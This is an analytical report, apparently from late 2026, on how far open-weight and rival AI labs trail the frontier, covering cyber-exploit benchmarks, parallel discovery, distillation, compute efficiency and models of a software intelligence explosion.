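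The October and December estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the gap halved. Epoch AI measured only cybersecurity, and its cyber index includes many benchmarks that the general ECI does not. Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores across many subjects, which had already put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind in June. A new release can also change the gap abruptly. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

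It is therefore hard to tell whether the gap is closing. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for models from most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. On the general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025 and four months, or 8 points, the following spring. Over a longer period, the gap in points has narrowed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that reran old benchmarks, describes Meta's Llama-2-70B from July 2023 as the first open model to approach the frontier. That model was almost 13 points behind GPT-4 in Epoch AI's scores.

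A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If the best score rose steadily, a seven-month lag equals about 36 percentage points.

### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

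The best case for a large lead in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic said the model could discover software vulnerabilities on its own. The company withheld it from general release and gave it to selected organizations so they could fix their software first.

Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Some evidence of a practical effect came later. In June, 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos was released, though other models and greater effort by human researchers may have contributed.

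Being seven months ahead of trend means that a model this good would have appeared about seven months later if progress had continued at its earlier pace. It doesn't mean being seven months ahead of rivals. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found it was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI counts the two models' results among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing in 2023.

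Open-weight models took longer. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The most capable models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In the simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its average understates what a persistent attacker could do with it.

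In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench and counted 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, close to the 56 that Mythos Preview achieved. On this test, GLM-5.3 nearly matched an exceptional closed model after about four months. Anthropic is a competitor that wants to draw attention to the dangers of such releases, but it had little reason to exaggerate how quickly a rival had caught up with its own model.

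By matching Mythos Preview, Z.ai appears to have caught up with where the leaders were in April, but it was still far behind where they appeared to be that summer. Mythos Preview's 56 exploits represent a success rate of 14%, while the leading models in the government test a month before GLM-5.3's release succeeded about 49% of the time. The two tests may have used different settings, so the difference is only a rough guide.

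Mythos Preview is another example of how public scores can misdate a company's progress. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to everyone in June, belongs to the same class of model. Based on Fable 5's ECI score, Anthropic seems to have reached this level 47 days after OpenAI. But if Mythos Preview was already about as capable in April, Anthropic reached it at about the same time as OpenAI or earlier.

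Epoch AI leaves out models with too few public benchmark results and notes that leading companies do not always release their best models. METR's assessment, for example, included three unreleased Anthropic models. Leaving out unreleased models makes the gap between closed and open developers look smaller than it is. It is less clear how this affects the order of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because each may have better models that it has not released. A company that releases quickly will look further ahead of a more cautious rival than it is.

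### A forecast that one company would pull away

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, projected that the leading developer would start pulling away from its rivals by late 2025. The fictional leader, OpenBrain, builds the largest data centers and uses its own models to speed up its research, while its rivals trail by three to nine months.

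No company had such a lead in public models at the end of 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.4 on the ECI, on November 18. OpenAI passed it on December 11 with GPT-5.2, which scored 153.8. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, scored 149.6. That put Anthropic about three and a half months behind by the strict rule, within the range that the scenario gave for rivals. But METR's estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice its original estimate for GPT-5, which Opus 4.5 nearly matched on the ECI. Anthropic was behind on general benchmarks but probably ahead of GPT-5 on long software tasks, so there was no single leader.

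The events of 2026 fit the forecast only slightly better. Mythos Preview was the kind of sudden advance that the scenario describes, but GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic then both pulled ahead of Google, but Google was back at the top of one major index by October. These three leaders were closer to one another than to several other companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, which were at least eight months behind in the spring.

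The forecast could still come true later than predicted. In the scenario, the leader pulls away because its AI speeds up its research. METR's estimate that AI has helped roughly double the pace of Anthropic's progress, and accounts for most of that increase, dates only from November 2026. A lead from this source would appear first in unreleased models, so the fact that three companies trade places on public indexes is good evidence that nobody had pulled far ahead by the time the ranked models were trained, but weaker evidence about the models the companies now use internally.

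## Why the gaps stay small: parallel discovery, copying and computing power

Companies may stay close because they make the same discoveries at about the same time, because they copy one another, or because they can afford similar amounts of computing power. The reason matters because each would stop applying under different conditions. Secrecy would prevent copying but not parallel discovery, and neither would much help a company that cannot get enough chips.

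### Simultaneous invention

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, thinks such close races are common. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. It concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, and does not depend on any one inventor. Ogburn reasoned that inventions mostly recombine earlier ones, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*. The sociologist Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963)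 adds a second condition, that enough researchers must be paying attention to the problem. Leading AI companies meet both conditions, because their researchers read the same papers and work on the same well-known problems.

But a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out everything that nobody invented. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton analyzed the 1922 list and found inventors to be almost interchangeable, which is a weaker claim than inevitability. Suppose that many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given invention, so that on average one of them succeeds. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution:

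P(n inventors) = μⁿ · e^(−μ) / n!

If possible inventions have an average of μ = 1 inventor each, 26% have two or more inventors, but 37% have none. A historian would find many simultaneous inventions but wouldn't notice the ones nobody made. If μ rises to 3, 80% have two or more inventors and only 5% have none. Parallel discovery should therefore become more common as more researchers or AI agents search for the same things.

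### Two refutations on one day

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis was that even the best possible method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition is an "or" of at most three variables or their negations.

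OpenAI and Anthropic both date their discovery to October 16. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the core algorithm without human input, and that Anthropic published its paper a few hours after OpenAI's on October 26. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, the two proofs were almost identical, and Impagliazzo was shocked that everything had happened on the same day.

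If each company had been equally likely to find the proof on any day in a two-month period, the chance of both finding it on the same day would have been 1 in 60. But the companies were trying many problems at once, which makes the coincidence less surprising. If both had solved 60 of the same problems in those two months, they would, on average, have solved one of them on the same day. Refuting this hypothesis was also an obvious thing to try. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) notes that Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, had long doubted it in public.

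A month later, on November 23, both companies published proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which dates from 1979 and says that some easily defined polynomials cannot be calculated efficiently. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic published about six hours before OpenAI and that the two approaches differed. Publication dates are weaker evidence than discovery dates, since a company with a finished proof has a strong incentive to release it as soon as a rival does. But six hours is little time to find, write up and formalize such a proof, so OpenAI probably had most of it before Anthropic published.

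Nearly identical proofs suggest that there was one natural way to prove the result, but a leak could also explain the similarity. Different proofs make a leak less likely and show that different methods can reach the same result.

Cryptography provides a third case. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of December 5, 2026, says that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, lists Google, Microsoft and Apple among the other companies urging a rapid move to newer methods. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same weaknesses. But the discoveries came from unreleased models, which public rankings leave out, and they suggest that neither company was far ahead of the other internally, at least in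 this field.

### How a rumor can break independence

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers began the work on September 1, after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones, using about 10,000 agents and spending millions of dollars.

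The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that rumors of their method reached OpenAI before the pair could publish. OpenAI denies having seen their work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

Even by OpenAI's account, a rumor of success prompted its effort, so the effort was not fully independent. Such a rumor can be valuable even without details of the method. If an attempt costs $3 million and a company thinks it has a 5% chance of success, the company would expect to spend $60 million per solution. If a rumor then convinces the company that the problem is within reach of current models and raises its estimate to 50%, the expected cost falls to $6 million.

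The two teams also shared a published source. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach that OpenAI's model used. So even if no rumor had circulated, both teams could still have started from the same idea. Merton expected parallel discoveries to happen this way, but the shared source also means that the two results are not independent evidence that any route would lead to the same result.

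Something similar happened with chatbots in late 2022, when OpenAI learned that Anthropic was developing one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to speed up work on their own. HotNews' *„Război total”. În culisele luptei pentru putere*, drawing on a Reuters investigation, reports that ChatGPT came out two weeks later. To stop rivals from following, a company would have to hide what it was attempting, how it was doing it, and whether it had succeeded.

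### Published methods and people who change jobs

Much of what a developer needs to know is public. Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power needed to develop each one. Researchers could still have developed about half of them if they had been limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips, or to the computing power used to train GPT-2. A company with few chips can therefore rediscover many useful methods even if nobody publishes them. But among the innovations that took significant resources, the computing power needed doubled every year, so rediscovery is getting harder for such companies. The catalog also covers only two models, both from developers that described their methods openly. The methods that OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret could take more computing power to develop.

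People carry knowledge between companies, too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was previously a researcher at OpenAI. Even if researchers take no documents when they change employers, they still know which experiments failed, and this can save a rival months of work.

Anthropic evidently thinks that others could copy its current methods. When METR reported on the acceleration of Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted so much because the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A company has other reasons to keep its methods private, but the concern about a roadmap makes sense only if the methods are valuable and easy to imitate.

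Developers all train on the public web, which probably explains some of the wrong answers their models have in common. The web also contains more and more text written by AI models, so a company can learn from a rival's model without trying to.

### Distillation

Distillation is the deliberate version. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, collects its answers, and trains its own model, the student, to predict them. The student's average loss has the same two parts as in ordinary pretraining, with the teacher's probabilities T in place of the true ones and S for the student's:

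loss = H(T) + KL(T‖S)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, so distillation alone moves the student toward the teacher's level on the kinds of questions the developer asked. The student can do somewhat better if the developer discards the teacher's wrong answers before training, but it needs other methods to get far ahead.

The savings are largest for skills that models normally learn by trial and error. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning needs about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from. A teacher model that solves it half the time provides a correct solution in about two attempts. The teacher's written reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student model how to reach the answer, which is one reason for companies to hide it.

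On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

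The disagreement is mainly about how much distillation matters. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation is behind their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

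The size of the lag does not show whether a company relied on distillation or worked independently. Distillation would require waiting for the teacher model's release, collecting its answers and training on them, which could easily take several months. A company that worked independently with fewer chips could be just as far behind.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a more useful case. It nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws. Only selected organizations could use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai probably had little chance to train on Mythos Preview's answers and must have developed at least some of the ability itself. But Claude Fable 5, a similar model, was already public, so training on its answers could still have contributed.

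### The limits of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the US government and American developers acted against two of the supposed reasons for China's small lag, chip rentals abroad and distillation. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia, and the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals in November. American developers made distillation harder by increasingly hiding their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defenses in October.

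This resembles a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one cause and researchers observe the effect. Estimates of the lag were fairly stable before the limits. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, although it is at least eight months behind on the ECI. Mozilla gave the same three-to-six-month range for open-weight models in September. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could now grow to nine months.

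If it does, that would be evidence that Chinese companies had depended on American technology, but it would not show which kind. If the lag grew from six months to nine, the extra three months could come from having fewer chips, from losing distillation, or from both. The two effects may also interact. Distillation saves computing power, so losing it hurts more when chips are scarce.

The early signs differ between companies. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling more with hidden reasoning, and it is moving its software to Huawei's far weaker chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs two quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when running models.

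Changes in measurement could also make the gap look larger. In the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models do worse on some of the tests it added. American companies' models also improved quickly over the same period, which would widen the gap in points even if the lag in months stayed the same.

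It is too early to expect much effect from the rental rules. Pretraining a large model can take more than a month, and post-training and testing add more time, so most models released by early December must have had their main training before the rules changed. Sebastian Raschka's December 3 estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind is therefore weak evidence that the limits have failed.

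Researchers could separate the effects of a chip shortage from those of losing access to teacher models by looking at different stages of training. A chip shortage should slow the fall in pretraining loss, while losing access to teacher models should mainly hurt skills learned in post-training, such as long programming tasks. The effect on pretraining is easy to check for Chinese developers that publish their base models. Comparing Chinese developers with American companies outside the leading group would also help, because hidden reasoning affects those companies but the chip rules do not.

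### How much computing power explains

If computing power mostly determines capability, companies with similar numbers of chips will stay close whatever they copy. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions:

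ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c · log₁₀(C) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

- y is the model's score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing.
- C is the computing power used in training, which they estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
- δ_t is the advantage of models from a given period over earlier ones, which represents progress that all developers share.
- ν_j is the advantage of a given developer over small developers, its "secret sauce".
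- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained about a particular model.
- β₀ and β_c are fitted constants.

They found a β_c of 0.789, so ten times as much computing power multiplies the odds of a correct answer, y/(1 − y), by e^0.789, or 2.2. A model that scored 50% would rise to 69%. Matching a developer's advantage through computing power alone takes 10^(advantage/β_c) times as much of it. Microsoft's advantage was 1.407, so a small developer would have needed 10^(1.407/0.789), or about 61, times as much computing power to get the same score.

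| Developer | Advantage (ν) | Standard error | Efficiency relative to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 times |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 times |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 times |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 times |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 times |

The 61-fold difference is between Microsoft and small developers, so it is weak evidence about the gaps between rivals at the frontier. OpenAI's estimated advantage over Google is less than twofold. That estimate is very uncertain, because the standard errors are so wide that OpenAI could be anywhere from less efficient than small developers to hundreds of times more efficient.

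Efficiency also varies within companies. After adjusting for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so a company's proprietary methods evidently don't guarantee an efficient model every time.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. The best model in the first period they studied, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Computing power grew about 5,000-fold between them. On the equation's logarithmic scale, the score rose by 2.5. More computing power added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while GPT-4.5's relative inefficiency subtracted 1.3. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.) Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely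 to keep a lead without better access to computing power.

This comparison mostly explains why the frontier moved between 2023 and 2025, not why one company was ahead of another on a given day. Among 122 models from major developers, computing power accounted for about 45% of the variation in scores, so differences in skill could matter much more there.

The 5,000-fold figure also depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's size. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the fitted equation predicts for an OpenAI model with a quarter of that computing power, as would be expected if the estimate were too high. If models that rely on such estimates are excluded, the best model in the last period was DeepSeek V3, which used about 80 times as much computing power as Llama 2 70B. More computing power still contributed the most in that comparison, at 1.5, compared with 0.7 for shared progress.

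The study leaves out reasoning models such as o1, and its data end in March 2025, before most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning. It relies mainly on one benchmark, but a check on competition mathematics gave a similar result, with computing power accounting for 73% of the best model's performance.

It also counts help from teacher models as secret sauce. The smallest model from a major developer to pass a modest threshold on MMLU-Pro was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which took a fiftieth of the computing power of the first model to pass it. But Nvidia made Minitron by trimming a larger model and then distilling from it, and the calculation leaves out the computing power used to train the larger model. Some of what looks like superior efficiency therefore comes from learning from an existing model, either someone else's or the developer's own.

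### Anthropic's different answer

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan gave almost the opposite account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had usually been too high. The estimate for GPT-4.5 that Mertens and colleagues used was about 4 × 10^27, or 40 times that threshold. If models trained with so much less computing power are now much better, improved methods must have contributed a great deal.

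Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress broadly, as anything that reduces the training computing power needed for a given capability, including better data. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* is that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress.

The two accounts cover partly different things. Mertens and colleagues studied models without long reasoning on exam questions, up to early 2025. Kaplan had Anthropic's internal figures and described a period when post-training became much more important. Individual advances can still depend on scale. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large.

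Credit is also hard to divide between better methods and computing power, because some methods help more at larger scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, an older network design, grows with computing power. The equation in the "secret sauce" study assumes that a better method has the same effect as multiplying computing power by a fixed factor at every scale, so the study could attribute to scale alone gains that came from scale and better methods together.

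Anthropic has emphasized both. In May 2026, while arguing for American export controls, it called computing power the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. In December, Kaplan still described it as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible if a company needs most of its chips for experiments rather than the final training run. Better algorithms would then drive progress, but the companies with the most chips would find more of those algorithms.

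Chips alone are not enough to put a company at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Meta had a large supply but was four months behind the frontier in April 2026.

### How long each kind of lead would last

If a lead comes from chips, a rival can wait until better methods let it reach the same level with the chips it has. Suppose the leader used k times as much computing power, and the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. The rival then catches up with the leader's present level after:

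months = 12 · ln(k) / ln(g)

Estimates of g vary widely. Earlier research found that the requirement fell about threefold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured only how quickly developers matched levels that someone had already reached, and found that the requirement fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

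| Fall in required computing power per year | Wait for a rival with half the computing power | Wait for a rival with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 25 months |
| 6 times | 5 months | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months |

At most of these rates, a twofold difference in chips therefore gives a lead of only a few months, which fits the small gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The higher rates may be misleading, though. A commenter on the MIRI post objects that they depend heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match those two with much less computing power, without any new discovery.

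The formula also assumes that the rival gets the better methods. If the leader discovers them and keeps them secret, the rival has to find them itself, and a lead in chips could last much longer than the table suggests.

A lead that comes only from a better method might last weeks if employees leave or rumors spread, but it could last years if nobody else finds the method. Outsiders would have trouble predicting such a lead, since a new idea doesn't require a new data center. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a secret method that doubled efficiency would give a lead of about five months, the same as having twice as many chips.

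The hardest lead to close would combine more computing power with secrecy. A company with many more chips could run experiments too large for its rivals to run, keep the results secret, and hide its models' reasoning so that nobody could distill it. Barnett's finding that the most demanding innovations need twice as much computing power each year suggests that such a lead is becoming more feasible. For now, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all run large experiments, so if one of them keeps a method secret, the other two could plausibly discover it themselves.

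## How AI research done by AI could make progress explosive

Parallel discovery, copying and similar chip supplies have kept the leading companies close while people have done most of the research. If AI systems took over that work, progress could become much faster.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far exceeds the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

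The argument shows that improvement could continue without people, but not that it would speed up. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better than itself, that successor designs one that is 5% better again, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but the total gain levels off at about 21%. An explosion requires better machines to raise the pace of research faster than new improvements become harder to find.

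### From better software to more researchers

Most recent work concerns a narrower version of Good's idea, the software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. Building chip factories takes years, so an explosion that needed new ones would be slower and easier to notice. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, examines whether better software alone could cause an explosion. Software here means everything except the chips: network designs, training methods, data, and the tools built around a model.

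The loop has four steps.

1. A developer trains a model that can do every task in AI research, from choosing a question to running the experiment.
2. The developer uses the chips that trained the model to run copies of it. Training takes vastly more computing power than running one copy, so there can be a lot of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second, and that this would rise to many millions within a few years.
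3. The copies find better software. The same abilities now take less computing power, or the same computing power gives a better model.
4. The developer applies the improvement, and the same chips now run more copies, or more capable ones. These do more research than the last group did, and the loop returns to step three.

The number of copies can overstate how much research they would do. The first model able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, though later gains in efficiency would raise that figure.

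Eth and Davidson estimate that human researchers were doubling the efficiency of AI software about every six months, and guess that full automation would cut this to a month or two. That would be a one-time jump in speed. For progress to become explosive, the doubling time would also have to keep shrinking afterwards.

### When each doubling comes sooner

A toy example in the paper illustrates the condition. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even with twice as many researchers.

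Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and the four researchers finish the third in just over a month. Research is still getting harder, but the workforce is growing faster than the amount of work each doubling takes. The dividing line between progress speeding up and slowing down is a doubling that takes exactly twice as much work as the one before.

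Economists describe this with a single number, the returns to software research, or r. It is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With S for the level of software and E for all the research effort so far:

S ∝ E^r, so E ∝ S^(1/r)

Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one. On fixed chips, the amount of research done each month is proportional to S, so it doubles with every doubling of the software. Dividing the work by the speed gives:

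length of a doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take 30 days. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

| r | Length relative to previous doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
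|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 60 days | 143 days | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 7.5 days | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so even an endless series of doublings takes a finite time. If each doubling takes q times as long as the previous one, the total is 1/(1 − q) times the length of the first. That is about 9 times for r = 1.2 and about 3.4 times for r = 2. If the first doubling takes a month, the calculation, taken literally, implies that software would become infinitely efficient after about 9 months for r = 1.2 and about 3.4 months for r = 2.

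Progress cannot become infinite, so the formula must stop applying at some point. A chip performs a limited number of operations per second, any task takes at least some of them, and a given set of data contains only so much to learn. As software approaches these limits, further gains must become harder to find, so r must eventually fall below 1. How much progress comes before that depends on how far away the limits are, which r does not measure.

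Progress could still be fast if r is below 1. With r at 0.8 and a first doubling of one month, software would become about 115 times as efficient in the first year, compared with four times at the human pace of one doubling every six months.

### What past research suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast the software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled twice while cumulative effort doubled once, r was 2.

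Eth and Davidson collect central estimates from Epoch AI for five fields.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

They put the most weight on image recognition because it most resembles modern AI, and they mention a preliminary finding that r is at least as high for language models. They conclude that r is probably above 1, but the 90% interval for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling took 30 days, the tenth would take almost five months at an r of 0.8 and less than a day at an r of 2.4.

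The estimates also have an important bias. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers, but those researchers were getting more and better chips throughout the period, so some of the improvement attributed to them may have come from larger experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, the same growth in research labor might achieve less, and the true r would be lower.

The estimates also have a bias in the opposite direction, because they mostly measure how much less computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance and so leave out new abilities. AI systems doing research that became more insightful, and not only needed less computing power, would strengthen the loop. Nobody has a good way to measure this effect.

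### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, adds a starting speed and a ceiling to the model. It assumes that a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. It also assumes that the number of chips stays constant and that nobody pauses to check safety, take legal advice or understand what the systems have found.

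The results depend mainly on three uncertain numbers. Davidson and Houlden drew values for them at random from these ranges and ran the model many times.

| Assumption | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r when automation begins | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Further efficiency gains before the ceiling | a million-fold to 10^16-fold | 10^10 to 10^11-fold |

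Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that more than ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months were about 40% and 10%. They define a year of progress as a year at the recent pace, when both software and computing power were improving. They assume that each contributed half, so software alone would need six years' worth of its recent improvements to produce three years of overall progress.

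This result depends largely on the initial speed-up. A developer whose software improved six times as fast for a year would reach the three-year mark without any further acceleration. On the paper's assumptions, the chance of an initial speed-up of at least sixfold is about 60%. Someone who thinks r is below 1 could therefore still accept something close to the headline figure, while someone who doubts the initial speed-up should reject it even if r is high.

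The ceiling would also end the acceleration well before software reached it. In the model, progress accelerates only while r is above 1, and r falls by an equal amount with every doubling of software efficiency until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after only a sixth of the doublings, when software would be between ten and about 460 times as efficient as at the start. Progress would slow down from there, though it would still be very fast for a while. If r starts at 2, progress would accelerate for half of the doublings.

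The evidence for these ranges is thin. The range for the initial speed-up is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Their direct estimates of how much this kind of automation would accelerate AI progress ranged from twofold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of five. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the mean was 14. The range for the distance to the ceiling combines an estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning with a guess at how far software could improve beyond that. Davidson and Houlden write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

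Other forecasts differ more. Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that a software explosion would be unlikely to continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought in 2014 that AI could plausibly go from human level to far above it in days or weeks.

### Whether experiments would run short of chips

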